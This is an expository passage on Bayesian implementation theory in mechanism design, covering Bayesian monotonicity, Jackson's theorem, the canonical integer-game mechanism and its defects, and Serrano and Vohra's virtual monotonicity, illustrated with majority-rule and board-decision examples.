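In an exchange economy, people own goods and trade them. With complete information, several classic ways to choose good allocations satisfy Maskin monotonicity. Serrano and Vohra list the efficient allocations, the core and a version of the market equilibrium. With a private good and at least three reporters, Maskin monotonicity is enough for full implementation.

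With private information, much of this is lost. Palfrey and Srivastava (1986), in *On Bayesian Implementable Allocations*, went through the main candidates:

| Allocations | What defines them | Fully implementable? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Nobody can gain without someone else losing | No |
| Core | No group can do better by trading only among its members | No |
| Fair | Usually, efficient and envy-free | No |
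| Envy-free | Nobody prefers another person's share | Under some conditions |
| Lindahl | Each person pays a personal price for a public good | Under some conditions |
| Rational expectations | Traders also learn from the market prices | Under some conditions |

A "no" means that no mechanism has exactly these allocations as its equilibrium outcomes in every economy in the class they study. A designer may still be able to implement a particular efficient rule in a particular economy. But the result shows that efficiency alone does not guarantee uniqueness, which explains why Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, calls the condition "sometimes extremely restrictive".

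One way around the negative result is to change the equilibrium concept. *Coalitional Bayesian Nash Implementation* considers equilibria that no group of traders can profitably deviate from together. It constructs a game in which the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the private core, a version of the core for traders with different information. The designer then has to assume that traders can coordinate on leaving a bad equilibrium.

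### Majority rule

The three-reporter example shows that, of the condition's two halves, only (1) can fail when everyone wants the same thing. If all three reporters are honest, majority rule gives each of them 1, the highest possible payoff. No type could prefer any y to that, so (2) always holds.

It does fail when everyone always says tb. The others' reports are then the same in every state, so any y an objector proposes gives one fixed lottery between a and b. Both types prefer b to a, so neither can do better than b, which the deception already gives them for certain.

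Only four of the 63 deceptions are beyond objection in this way. In all four, each reporter names a fixed type whatever its real type, and at least two of them name tb. If any reporter's message still depends on its type, some reporter can use it to object. Suppose reporters 1 and 2 always claim tb but reporter 3 is honest. The outcome is still always b. But when reporter 1 has type ta, it could ask for a whenever reporter 3 says ta, since two clues for a are enough to justify choosing a. That raises reporter 1's expected payoff from 0.64 to 0.84.

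With complete information, majority rule would satisfy Bayesian monotonicity. If a is right and everyone claims otherwise, every reporter knows that a is right and would ask for it. Private information causes the failure only in combination with a lopsided prior. If q, the probability of type tb, were 0.6 instead of 0.8, a reporter of type ta would think a right with probability 0.64 and would object to everyone saying tb, so majority rule would still satisfy the condition. It fails when q exceeds about 0.71, because a reporter of type ta then expects the other clues to point to b and thinks b is more likely to be right.

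Palfrey and Srivastava found that the condition fails even in their private-values version, where type ta likes a and type tb likes b. Suppose again that everyone says tb. A reporter of type ta would like to ask for a. For (1) to hold, y must give a when the other two both say tb. But the other two also both say tb 64% of the time when everyone is honest, so y would then give type ta at least 0.64, compared with 0.36 under majority rule, and (2) fails.

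This argument assumes that y must choose a or b outright. If the designer can use lotteries, she can offer a smaller reward: when both others say tb, she picks a or b with equal probability, and in every other case she picks b. When everyone is honest, objecting gives type ta 0.32 instead of 0.36 and type tb 0.68 instead of 0.96, so neither objects. When everyone says tb, objecting gives type ta 0.5 instead of 0, so the objection now works against this deception. With common values a lottery doesn't help, because both types already get the option they think best.

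### Giving a reporter information about the others

Since an objector has to judge what the others are hiding, a designer might want to tell it something about them. Yan studies when this helps, using a firm whose board must decide whether to invest in a product, carry on as before or leave the market. A senior and a junior analyst each privately see a signal of high or low demand. A chief executive and a compliance officer have no private information but do care about the decision. The board wants the following rule:

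| Senior, junior signal | Probability | Decision | Pay to each analyst | Chief executive's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 1/3 | invest | 1 | 7 |
| high, low | 1/6 | carry on | 0 | 6 |
| low, high | 1/6 | leave | 0 | 3 |
| low, low | 1/3 | leave | 1 | 1 |

The analysts care only about their pay, which they get when their reports agree. Honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so are always saying "high", always saying "low", and always reporting the opposite of the truth.

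The compliance officer can break the first two false equilibria. She gets 2 if the firm carries on, 0 if it leaves and −1 if it invests. To break the "always high" equilibrium, she can ask the board to carry on after two high reports and to invest after any other pair. If the analysts are honest, this gives her 0 on average, the same as under the board's rule. If they always say "high", it raises her payoff from −1 to 2.

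Nobody can break the equilibrium in which both analysts always lie. The reports then have the same probabilities as honest ones; for example, both are high a third of the time. The chief executive and the compliance officer, whose preferences don't depend on the signals, therefore get the same average payoff from any y whether the analysts lie or not. The analysts' beliefs do depend on their signals, but an analyst who saw "high" and thinks his colleague is lying expects the same reports as one who saw "low" and thinks his colleague is honest. Any y that made the first analyst object would make the second object too, which would violate (2).

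Yan now gives the chief executive a noisy signal of what the junior analyst saw. Suppose it is right 60% of the time. If it points to "high", she thinks two high signals (probability 0.40) are more likely than two low ones (0.27), and she can ask the board to swap the decisions and payments for these two cases. The swap lowers her average payoff by 0.8 when the analysts are honest and raises it by 0.8 when they both lie. If her signal points to "low", she can swap the two cases in which the analysts disagree, which raises her payoff by 0.2 if they lie. Any accuracy above one half is enough, and Yan concludes that the board can now fully implement its rule.

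Yan generalises this to reporters with private values. Honesty must be a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism for the reporter who receives the signal, so that the extra information gives it no reason to lie. That reporter must also prefer honest reports to the deception in at least two suitable cases, so that it has a useful swap to propose whatever the signal shows. The theorem needs a separate reporter of this kind for each deception that nobody could break before.

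Such signals do not help a designer who needs only one truthful equilibrium. If honesty is optimal for a reporter after every value of the signal, it is also optimal on average without the signal. The converse can fail, so extra information can only make incentive compatibility harder to satisfy.

The positive result in effect assumes that the board knows the chief executive's signal, because Yan treats each value of the signal as a separate problem with its own version of (2). If only she knows the signal, it becomes part of her type. A chief executive whose signal pointed to "low" would then *gain* 0.8 by asking for the first swap when the analysts are honest, so (2) fails. No other objection can solve this problem in Yan's example. If the analysts lie and the chief executive also misreports her signal, the reports have the same joint probabilities as honest ones. Since nobody's preferences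 depend on the signals, lying is then an equilibrium of every mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. This is partly because the numbers are symmetric. If two high signals had been more likely than two low ones from the start, the chief executive could have proposed the first swap without any signal.

In the majority example, a private hint would be enough to rule out the deception in which everyone says tb. Suppose a reporter of type ta receives a hint, right 70% of the time, about whether at least one of the others also has type ta. A positive hint raises the reporter's probability that a is right from 0.36 to 0.57, so it would ask for a. The designer doesn't need to know what the hint was, because honest reports give everyone the highest possible payoff, so no hint could make a reporter object to them.

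## The mechanism that makes Bayesian monotonicity sufficient, and its defects

Bayesian monotonicity guarantees that, for every deception that changes the outcome, some reporter would object. To use this guarantee, a designer must add messages that let that reporter object without creating new false equilibria. A standard construction does this for every rule that meets the conditions. It includes a contest to name the highest number, and many of the complaints about the theory concern that contest.

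### Why naming types is not enough

Nobody can object in a direct mechanism, because a reporter can only name a type. Choosing a different direct mechanism doesn't always help. In Palfrey and Srivastava's example of the two goods, the first person has two types and therefore two messages, one of which must lead to division A and the other to B. His type 2 is indifferent between the divisions, so he is equally willing to send the message that leads to A. The second person has only one type, so without the extra message N he has only one message to send.

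The same problem arises with any rule that treats all of a reporter's types differently. If a mechanism has only as many messages as types, and one of its equilibria gives the rule's outcomes, different types must send different messages in that equilibrium. The mechanism is therefore the direct mechanism with the types renamed, and it has the same false equilibria.

Palfrey shows the remedy at work on a rule that Holmström and Myerson had studied. Two people each have one of two equally likely types, independent of each other, and the designer wants the following choices:

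| | Second person has type 1 | Second person has type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person has type 1 | a | b |
| First person has type 2 | c | b |

The first person values a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0 if he has type 1, and at 0, 4 and 9 if he has type 2. Honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but so is the deception in which both people always claim type 2. The outcome is then always b. The first person can't change it alone, and the second, who prefers b to c, could only change it to c.

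Palfrey has the first person add the word "truth" or "lie" to his report. If he says "lie", the designer replaces the second person's claimed type with the other one. Saying "lie" gains him nothing when the second person is honest, because swapping two equally likely types leaves the odds unchanged. When the second person always claims type 2, however, saying "lie" gets the first person a instead of b if he has type 1, and c instead of b if he has type 2, and he prefers the change in both cases. The second person would then rather claim type 1 to get b back, so the deception is no longer an equilibrium. According to Palfrey, no other false equilibrium replaces it, but this is true only if nobody randomises.

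### Jackson's theorem

An extra message like "lie" suits one particular rule. To show that Bayesian monotonicity is sufficient in general, economists needed a recipe that works for all rules, and Jackson found the conditions under which one exists. With at least three reporters and an economic environment, a designer can fully implement a set of rules if and only if the set satisfies closure and Bayesian monotonicity and every rule in it is incentive compatible. For a set of rules, Bayesian monotonicity requires an objection only to deceptions that lead to a rule outside the set.

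Palfrey admits that the term "economic" is vague. The proof needs enough disagreement that, whatever the state and the outcome, at least two reporters would each prefer some other outcome. An exchange economy meets this requirement, because everyone would like to own the entire stock of goods and only one person can. So does any problem in which the designer can hand out money that everyone values.

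The three reporters with clues about a and b are not in an economic environment, because they are all completely satisfied when the designer picks the right option. Jackson's main theorem therefore doesn't cover a group of informed people who only want the right decision, unless the designer can also give them something to compete for.

Maskin and Sjöström's survey *Implementation Theory* (2002) gives an example of a set of rules that violates closure, with two states and two outcomes. Say a town wants to send one road crew out in dry years and the other in wet years, and doesn't care which crew gets which. Two rules are acceptable, "crew a if dry, crew b if wet" and the reverse. A mechanism that implements both must have an equilibrium for each crew in each kind of year. But everyone knows which kind of year it is, so what the reporters do in dry years doesn't constrain what they do in wet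 ones, and they could settle on crew a every year. Closure requires the town to accept "always a" and "always b" too.

A reporter who couldn't tell dry years from wet ones would have to send the same message in both, and his uncertainty would connect the two cases. *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation* (Saglam, 2008) proves that every set of rules satisfies closure exactly when the possible states meet a condition called "connection". The idea is that if one can get from any possible state to any other in steps, each between two states that some reporter can't tell apart, then the reporters never have common knowledge of being in one group of states rather than another, and closure imposes no restriction. Connection holds whenever every combination of types is possible. Jackson's theorem then needs only incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity, even for sets of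 rules.

### The canonical mechanism

The construction is simplest for a single rule f in an exchange economy with at least three reporters, a finite number of types and every combination of types possible. The version here follows Palfrey's, with a small change that makes the proof easier to check. Each reporter's message has three parts:

- a type;
- an objection, or nothing. An objection is a rule y whose outcome depends only on the types the *other* reporters name;
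- a whole number, 0 or higher.

Call a message plain if it contains no objection and the number is 0. The outcome depends on how many messages are plain.

1. **Agreement.** If all the messages are plain, the designer applies f to the named types.
2. **A lone objector.** If exactly one message isn't plain, the designer checks whether it contains an objection y that no type of that reporter would prefer to f if everyone were honest. This is inequality (2) of Bayesian monotonicity, and she can check it because the model assumes that she knows each type's beliefs and utilities. If y passes, she applies y to the other reporters' named types. If it fails, or if the reporter sent only a number, she applies f to the named types as before.
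3. **The integer game.** If two or more messages aren't plain, the reporter with the highest number gets the entire stock of goods and everyone else gets nothing. A tie goes to whichever of the tied reporters comes first on a list.

If everyone is honest and sends plain messages, nobody can gain by deviating alone. Naming a false type gains nothing, because f is incentive compatible. Raising an objection that passes the check doesn't help either, because an objection passes only if no type prefers y to f when everyone is honest. A number changes nothing if only one person sends it. So honest, plain messages form an equilibrium with the right outcomes.

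Suppose an equilibrium sometimes leads to the integer game. At least two reporters then get nothing. Any of them could keep the rest of his message and raise his number above any number the others ever name. He would then win whenever the integer game is played. In all other cases the higher number makes no difference, because a lone reporter's number has no effect and his objection, if he made one, still counts. He therefore gains by deviating, so the original messages were not an equilibrium.

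Suppose instead that an equilibrium sometimes leads to a lone objector. The mechanism requires at least three reporters, so at least two others have sent plain messages, and at most one of them can be getting the entire stock. One who isn't can name a high number, which starts the integer game, and win it. If nobody else has objected, he loses nothing by naming the number. So this can't be an equilibrium either.

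That leaves equilibria in which every type sends a plain message. The reporters may still be lying about their types according to some deception α, which makes the outcome f∘α. If α changes the outcome in some possible state, Bayesian monotonicity guarantees that some type of some reporter has an objection y that satisfies both inequalities. Inequality (2) ensures that y passes the designer's check, and inequality (1) ensures that the type gains by sending it. Every remaining equilibrium therefore gives the outcome that f prescribes.

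An objection can upset a false agreement, and the integer game's only role in this argument is to keep that objection from becoming part of a new equilibrium. Without the game, reporters could settle on a pattern in which one of them always objects and the outcome is wrong.

If some combinations of types are impossible, the reporters may still name one, so the designer needs an outcome for that case too. Palfrey notes that the designer can destroy the goods if the economy permits it. He also extends the proof beyond exchange economies to settings where each reporter has a favourite outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's type and that he strictly prefers to every other reporter's favourite. The winner of the integer game then gets his favourite outcome.

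### When nearly everyone is satisfied

Outside economic environments, the integer game can have an equilibrium. Suppose the winner chooses between a and b in the example with three clues, and all three reporters send numbers and ask for b whatever their types. Even a reporter of type ta thinks b is more likely to be right, so none of them has a reason to name a higher number than the others.

Maskin dealt with this problem under complete information by adding a condition called no veto power. If all reporters, or all but one, consider an outcome the best available, the rule must choose it. An equilibrium in which nearly everyone gets what he wants then does no harm, because the rule prescribes the same outcome. The condition can be demanding. If three inspectors always want approval, the designer must approve every machine to satisfy it.

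With private information, Bayesian monotonicity and no veto power together aren't sufficient, as Jackson shows by an example. Different regions of the mechanism can apply in different states. A reporter who knows only his own type may face some types of the others that send plain lies and other types that start the integer game, so his expected utility averages over both situations. Bayesian monotonicity guarantees an objector only when everyone sends plain lies in every state. Jackson therefore combines the two conditions into one, monotonicity-no-veto. Roughly, it also requires an objector when the reporters follow a deception in some states and nearly everyone gets his favourite outcome in the rest. With closure, incentive compatibility and at least three reporters, it is sufficient in any environment.

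Monotonicity-no-veto is not necessary for full implementation, however. According to Maskin and Sjöström, Dutta and Sen constructed a rule that violates it but can still be fully implemented. Palfrey adds that Dutta and Sen found a weaker sufficient condition, extended unanimity, for cases with at least three reporters where every combination of types is possible.

Duggan proves that monotonicity-no-veto reduces to Bayesian monotonicity when the reporters' interests conflict, which agrees with Jackson's result for economic environments. But he shows that if there are uncountably many states, assuming such a conflict restricts the reporters' beliefs in an unnatural way. He replaces this assumption with interiority, which he shows holds in economies with private and public goods, and whenever the designer can use lotteries, provided that each reporter's favourite outcome depends only on his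 own type. Incentive compatibility and an extended form of Bayesian monotonicity are then together necessary and sufficient for implementation.

### Two reporters

With two reporters, a lone objector faces only one other person. If the outcome already gives that person everything he wants, he has no reason to start the integer game, and the wrong outcome can persist.

The designer may also be unable to tell who is lying. Suppose two reporters both know the state, but the first names s and the second names t. To deter both from lying, she needs an outcome that the second reporter likes no better than f(s) in state s and the first likes no better than f(t) in state t. Such an outcome may not exist. Palfrey explains that Dutta and Sen, in *2-person Bayesian implementation* (1994), adapted this requirement to private information and characterised what two reporters can implement in economic environments.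 A designer can sometimes succeed with two reporters, as in the example with the words "truth" and "lie", but she has to check more than Jackson's conditions.

### A contest without a best reply

A reporter in the integer game always wants a higher number than the one he has named. The proof rules out equilibria in this game only because no choice is best. If real people ended up in the game, the theory would not predict what they would do.

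Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed that such "tail-chasing" lets a designer implement anything, under a basic condition on preferences. He assumed only that reporters avoid weakly dominated strategies, and required the right outcome whichever of the remaining strategies they use. The designer can have a reporter name a number with every unwanted strategy, and make each number slightly worse than the next, so that naming 5 is worse than naming 6, naming 6 is worse than naming 7, and so on. Every version of the unwanted strategy is then dominated and ruled out, even though there is no best version for the reporter to use instead.

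Jackson proposed allowing only bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy. Under this restriction, a single rule is implementable in undominated strategies only if it is strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is best for each reporter whatever the others do.

Jackson's 1992 result isn't directly about Bayesian equilibrium, but the canonical mechanism uses the same device, a contest won by whoever names the highest number. Capping the numbers doesn't fix it. If the cap is 100 and reporter 1 wins ties, it is an equilibrium for all three reporters to name 100, because reporter 1 takes everything and neither of the others can prevent this alone.

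Some defenders answer that nobody should run the canonical mechanism. Palfrey regards it as a means of proving that a mechanism exists, and expects that designers could remove much of the complexity in a particular application. Maskin and Sjöström argue similarly that the theory shows which rules are implementable in principle, and that its mechanisms look strange because they have to work for a huge range of rules. This is a good defence of the necessity of Bayesian monotonicity, since that proof covers every mechanism, including the sensible ones. It is a weaker defence of sufficiency, because a designer who refuses to use integer games can't implement a rule that only an integer game can implement. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden point out that even under complete information, the general sufficiency proofs rest on such games.

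Other economists have designed better mechanisms. Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1994), in *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms*, study bounded mechanisms under complete information, using equilibria in which nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. Their sufficient conditions hold in virtually all economic settings. Bounded mechanisms can sometimes work even without assuming equilibrium, if the designer accepts several outcomes in each state. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, show that a bounded mechanism can implement the set of all efficient outcomes. But neither result covers the general case of private information and a single desired rule.

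### Infinitely many messages

The integer game also needs infinitely many messages. The modulo game avoids this by having three reporters each name 1, 2 or 3, with the winner determined by the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. A reporter who knows the other two numbers can always choose his own so that he wins, and since only one reporter can win, no fixed choice of numbers is stable. Palfrey reports that Dutta and Sen used a variant of this game to build finite mechanisms for rules that satisfy extended unanimity, if the number of types is finite.

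But a finite mechanism doesn't always exist. *Bayesian Implementation: The Necessity of Infinite Mechanisms* (Dutta and Sen, 1994) constructs a rule for two outcomes and two reporters with two types each. A designer can fully implement this rule, but only with a mechanism that gives both reporters infinitely many messages. Dutta and Sen contrast this with complete information, where a finite environment never requires an infinite mechanism. So for this rule, the infinite message space isn't an artefact of a proof that has to cover every case. The example has only two reporters and violates unanimity, so it gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise in larger groups.

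### Randomising reporters

Most of these proofs cover only reporters who don't randomise, so they can miss unwanted equilibria in which reporters do. Palfrey's "truth" and "lie" mechanism has one. Suppose the first person names his true type and tosses a coin to choose between the two words. Whatever the second person claims, the designer treats him as type 1 half the time and as type 2 the other half. He can't influence the outcome, so he may as well be honest. If he is, the first person is indifferent between the two words and may as well toss the coin. This is an equilibrium, and the designer learns nothing useful from the second person.

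The modulo game has a similar flaw. If all three reporters pick numbers at random, each wins a third of the time whatever he does. The ordinary integer game avoids this particular equilibrium, because a reporter can pick a number high enough to beat the others' random choices almost every time. However, Bayesian monotonicity guarantees an objection to each single deception, but not to a random mix of deceptions that might need different objections. Palfrey also cites a complete-information example by Jackson in which every finite mechanism that implements the desired outcomes has unwanted mixed equilibria. Abreu and Matsushima later avoided mixed equilibria with finite mechanisms based on the repeated removal of dominated strategies.

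### Reporters who act together, and a designer who changes her mind

A Bayesian equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone. In the canonical mechanism, any two reporters can start the integer game together. If one of them names a very high number, he gets the entire stock and can share it with his partner, while the third reporter gets nothing. The rule that makes objections safe for the designer thus gives every pair a strong reason to conspire if they can trust each other to share.

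Maskin and Sjöström describe a mechanism by Sjöström (1999) that does better under complete information. It is bounded and works with three or more reporters, and its equilibria also withstand deviations by groups that can plan together but can't sign binding agreements. Maskin and Sjöström cite no counterpart for private information.

When reporters have private information, even honest conversation before they send their messages can add new equilibria, because they may learn about each other's types and coordinate in ways that the mechanism didn't allow for. According to Palfrey, he and Srivastava constructed "communication-proof" mechanisms for a wide range of economic environments. Under these mechanisms, talking beforehand doesn't change any type's expected utility in equilibrium.

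The designer must also be willing to carry out the outcomes she has announced. Maskin and Sjöström point out that she may not want to give everything to one person and nothing to the others, whatever she believes about the state. She can also learn about the state from an objection, by working out in which states the objector would have wanted to object, and she may then prefer an outcome other than the one he asked for. If the reporters expect her to change her mind, the objection may no longer be worth making, and the false equilibrium it was meant to remove can survive.

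## Approximate implementation and virtual monotonicity

Majority rule fails Bayesian monotonicity in the example with three clues, so no mechanism can fully implement it. The designer might instead accept a small probability of the wrong outcome, provided that she can make it as small as she likes.

### How close two rules are

Serrano and Vohra define the distance between two rules f and h as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes in any possible state:

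d(f, h) = max | f(S | t) − h(S | t) |, over all possible states t and all sets of outcomes S.

Here f(S | t) is the probability that f picks an outcome from S in state t. For example, a rule that picks the majority's option with probability 0.99 and the other option with probability 0.01 is at distance 0.01 from majority rule.

A rule f is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, the designer can fully implement some rule whose distance from f is less than ε. She may need a different mechanism for each ε, but full implementation requires every equilibrium of each mechanism to give the outcomes of the corresponding nearby rule.

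Because the distance is a maximum over states, the nearby rule has to be almost right even in rare states. The commander's scheme for questioning his officers meets a weaker standard, since it allows quite different decisions in some unlikely cases. But the distance doesn't depend on how bad an outcome is. A rule that causes a disaster with probability 0.001 is no further from f than one that causes a minor inconvenience with the same probability.

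### Why lotteries help under complete information

Suppose three reporters all know whether the state is s or t. In both states they value outcome a at 1 and outcome c at 0. They value b at 0.2 in state s and at 0.6 in state t. The designer wants a in state s and b in state t. If the state is t and everyone claims that it is s, she picks a, which is everyone's favourite. Nobody objects, so she can't fully implement the rule.

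Now suppose she responds to a claim of s by picking a with probability 0.98 and b and c with probability 0.01 each, but lets a reporter change these probabilities to 0.976, 0.02 and 0.004. The change moves 0.004 of probability from a to b and 0.006 from c to b. He loses 0.004 from the lower chance of a in either state, and nothing from the lower chance of c, which is worth nothing to him. From the higher chance of b he gains 0.002 if the state is s and 0.006 if it is t. So he asks for the change only when the claim is false.

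The general argument is similar. If a reporter maximises expected utility and his preferences over lotteries differ between two states, he would accept some small exchange of probabilities in one state and refuse it in the other. The designer can offer this exchange only if the outcomes he would give up already have positive probability. When she picks a for certain, he can only give up some of the probability of a, which he doesn't want to do.

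Maskin and Sjöström turn this into a short proof. They assume at least three reporters, a finite number of basic outcomes, and reporters who maximise expected utility and are never indifferent between all the outcomes. Every rule that depends only on the reporters' preferences is then virtually implementable. In the proof, the designer uses only lotteries that give every outcome some probability. No reporter has a favourite among these lotteries, because he would always prefer one that gives his best outcome slightly more probability, so the no-veto-power condition holds automatically.

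Matsushima published a version of this result in 1988, and Abreu and Sen published another in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (1991). They also treat the case of two reporters separately. In that case, some rules cannot be implemented even approximately, but the condition that determines which rules can be is much simpler than the one for exact implementation.

Lotteries don't help if preferences carry no information. The three inspectors who want approval whether or not the machine is safe have the same preferences over lotteries in both cases, so the designer can't even approximate "approve only if safe". Indifference can also prevent virtual implementation. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (2015) considers two players and two options, where the first player wants one option and the second doesn't care. The second player loses nothing by acting as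 if he agreed with the first or as if he wanted the other option, so the mechanism has two equilibria with different outcomes, and no rule that always picks an efficient option is virtually implementable.

### Virtual monotonicity

With private information, adding a little of every outcome may not be enough to make anyone object, because an objector has to compare whole rules, and the other reporters' lies affect what each rule gives him. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, proved that incentive compatibility and a second condition, which he called incentive consistency, are together sufficient for virtual implementation. According to Serrano and Vohra, his main result also assumes that each reporter's favourite outcome depends only on that reporter's own type. This assumption excludes the three reporters with clues. Even without it, only constant rules, which ignore the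 reports, would satisfy incentive consistency in their case.

Serrano and Vohra replaced incentive consistency with a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. A rule f satisfies virtual monotonicity if, for every deception α that changes the outcome of f in some possible state, there are a reporter i, a type tᵢ, an incentive compatible rule x and a rule y such that

(3) Uᵢ(y∘α | tᵢ) > Uᵢ(x∘α | tᵢ), and

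(4) Uᵢ(x | tᵢ′) ≥ Uᵢ(y* | tᵢ′) for every type tᵢ′ of reporter i,

where y* is again y with reporter i's own report fixed at αᵢ(tᵢ).

Virtual monotonicity differs from Bayesian monotonicity only in that x replaces f in both inequalities. The rule f now only determines which deceptions need an objection. The designer can use a different x for each deception, and x may be nothing like f. But x must be incentive compatible, because the designer will sometimes apply it to the reports and wants honesty to remain an equilibrium. An incentive compatible rule that satisfies Bayesian monotonicity also satisfies virtual monotonicity, since x can then be f itself.

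### A reversal for majority rule

In the three-clue example, again with q = 0.8, the troublesome deception is for everyone to say tb. Nobody can then ask for anything better than b.

Let x be a slightly faulty majority rule, which picks the majority's option with probability 0.96 and the other option with probability 0.04. Let y always pick b. The rule x is incentive compatible because, when the others are honest, lying lowers a reporter's expected payoff from 0.96 to about 0.67. A lie changes the majority only when the other two clues differ, which happens 32% of the time, and it then lowers the chance of a right decision from 0.96 to 0.04.

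The interim utilities of the two rules are:

| Reports | Reporter's own type | x | y (always b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | ta | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Everyone is honest | tb | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Everyone says tb | ta | 0.6288 | 0.64 |
| Everyone says tb | tb | 0.9232 | 0.96 |

When everyone says tb, x picks b with probability 0.96 and a with probability 0.04. A reporter of type tb believes b is right with probability 0.96, so x gives it 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232. It gets more from y, so it objects. When everyone is honest, y gives type tb no more than x does, and gives type ta much less, so neither type gains by objecting. Both inequalities therefore hold. Type tb objects even though it reports its true type in this deception.

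The objection is worthwhile because of the fault in x. Under majority rule itself, the deception gives type tb 0.96, the same as y, so an objector would gain nothing. Under x, the deception still produces the unpopular option a 4% of the time, and the objector can eliminate that. An honest group loses just as much from the fault, but switching to "always b" would bring a different loss, because the group would ignore clues that might point to a.

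The same x and y work against all 63 deceptions. Serrano and Vohra show that every deception makes majority rule pick the wrong option in some state where at least one reporter has type tb. That reporter gets 0.96 from y whatever anyone reports. It gets 0.96 from x if the reports never mislead the designer and less if they sometimes do, so it objects. Virtual monotonicity therefore holds for every rule in this example, and the designer can approximate any incentive-compatible rule.

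She can also make the fault smaller. If x picks the wrong option with probability 0.01, it gives honest reporters 0.99, so type tb now strictly prefers x to y when everyone is honest. When everyone says tb, type tb gets 0.9508 from x, still less than the 0.96 it gets from y. Serrano and Vohra point out that the fault can be arbitrarily small, so the reversal occurs at rules arbitrarily close to majority rule.

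### Using a distant reversal near f

It may seem odd that a reversal between x and y should help to implement a rule f that looks nothing like either. The designer brings it close to f by mixing. Define

fᵋ = (1 − ε) · f + ε · x and y′ = (1 − ε) · f + ε · y.

To apply fᵋ, the designer uses f with probability 1 − ε and x with probability ε. When reporters follow the deception, fᵋ and y′ have the part from f in common, so it cancels when an objector compares them:

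Uᵢ(y′∘α | tᵢ) − Uᵢ(fᵋ∘α | tᵢ) = ε · [Uᵢ(y∘α | tᵢ) − Uᵢ(x∘α | tᵢ)] > 0.

The objector still gains, but only ε times as much. When everyone is honest, nobody gains by replacing fᵋ with y′. Inequality (4) covers the part from x. In the part from f, fixing the objector's report at αᵢ(tᵢ) amounts to reporting a particular type, which can't benefit the objector because f is incentive compatible. So fᵋ, which is within ε of f, has the reversal that Bayesian monotonicity requires for this deception.

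The designer needs one nearby rule that works for all deceptions. If there are finitely many deceptions, she can average their rules x. An objector to a particular deception then replaces only the corresponding part of the average. In *Multiplicity of Mixed Equilibria in Mechanisms* (2009), Serrano and Vohra give a shorter proof that uses a single x for every deception. The nearby rule satisfies a version of Bayesian monotonicity, so their theorem on exact implementation applies to it. But the proof assumes an economic environment, so it doesn't cover majority rule in the example.

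### The theorem

Serrano and Vohra's original theorem is that, when there is no total indifference, a rule is virtually implementable if and only if it is incentive compatible and satisfies virtual monotonicity. Two reporters are enough, and the environment need not be economic. The theorem assumes a finite number of types and covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

The condition of no total indifference is a little stronger than its name suggests. It requires every type of every reporter to value at least two outcomes differently after learning that the others' types lie in a particular group of possible combinations, whichever group that is. A preference between outcomes over the full range of possible states is not enough. The proof needs the stronger assumption because a reporter who wins the integer game may win it only in some states, and cares only about the outcomes in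 those states.

The three reporters with clues meet the assumption. A reporter of type ta gives probability 0.64 to the case where both others have type tb, and b is right in that case. The three cases where a is right have a total probability of 0.36, so no selection of cases can make the two options equally good. For type tb, a is right in one case, with probability 0.04, and b is right in the other three, with probabilities 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, so again no selection can make the options equally good.

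The necessity of virtual monotonicity follows from the results on exact implementation. Suppose f is virtually implementable, and take a deception α that changes its outcome, so that f(α(t)) differs from f(t) by some amount δ in a possible state t. Choose a fully implementable rule g within ε of f, with ε below δ/2. Since g(t) is within ε of f(t) and g(α(t)) is within ε of f(α(t)), g(t) and g(α(t)) can't be equal, so α changes the outcome of g too. Because g is fully implementable, it is incentive compatible and satisfies Bayesian monotonicity, so some reporter has an objection y to g under α. Taking g as x gives the reversal that virtual monotonicity requires.

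This argument needs no qualification when every combination of types is possible, as in the example. If α(t) can't occur, f and g can be close and still differ by any amount at α(t). The same complication arose with Bayesian monotonicity.

### The mechanism

To prove sufficiency, Serrano and Vohra construct a mechanism that applies f most of the time and lets the reporters control the outcome the rest of the time. For each deception that changes the outcome of f, and each reporter who could object to it, the designer fixes a pair of rules x and y that satisfy (3) and (4). She chooses y so that it doesn't depend on the objector's report. She also makes a finite list of outcomes that includes, for every type and every group of states, two outcomes that the type values differently.

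Each reporter's message has four parts: a type, a choice of x or y from each of its pairs, an outcome from the list, and a whole number, 0 or higher. Call a message plain if it chooses x from every pair and the number is 0. The designer then decides as follows:

- With probability 1 − ε, she applies f to the named types.
- With probability ε/2, she picks a reporter at random and one of its pairs at random, and applies the rule it chose from that pair to the named types. A reporter who has no pairs gets some fixed incentive compatible rule instead.
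- With probability ε/2, she draws an outcome from the list. If at most one message isn't plain, all the outcomes on the list are equally likely. Otherwise the reporter with the highest number, k, wins the right to shift the odds. She picks the outcome it asked for with probability k/(k + 1), and draws from the whole list with probability 1/(k + 1). A tie goes to whichever reporter comes first in a fixed order.

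A winner who named 1 thus controls half of the draw, and one who named 99 controls 99% of it, but nobody can control all of it. An objection changes only a small part of the decision, whereas in the canonical mechanism it replaced all of it. The designer applies f to the named types with probability 1 − ε whatever else the reporters do.

The proof has four steps. The first shows that honest, plain messages form an equilibrium. A reporter gains nothing by naming a false type, because f and every x are incentive compatible, and nothing by choosing y from some pair, because of inequality (4). Doing both doesn't help, since the false report has no effect on y and can only hurt the reporter in the remaining parts. A single reporter can't start the integer game, so its number and its chosen outcome don't matter.

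Next, no equilibrium leads to the integer game. Suppose one did, and consider the type that wins with the highest number anyone names. It could name a higher number and ask for the outcome on the list that it likes best on average in the cases where it wins. Since it isn't indifferent among all the outcomes on the list, it prefers this one to a random draw. The higher number moves probability from the random draw to the outcome it prefers and changes nothing else, so the reporter gains.

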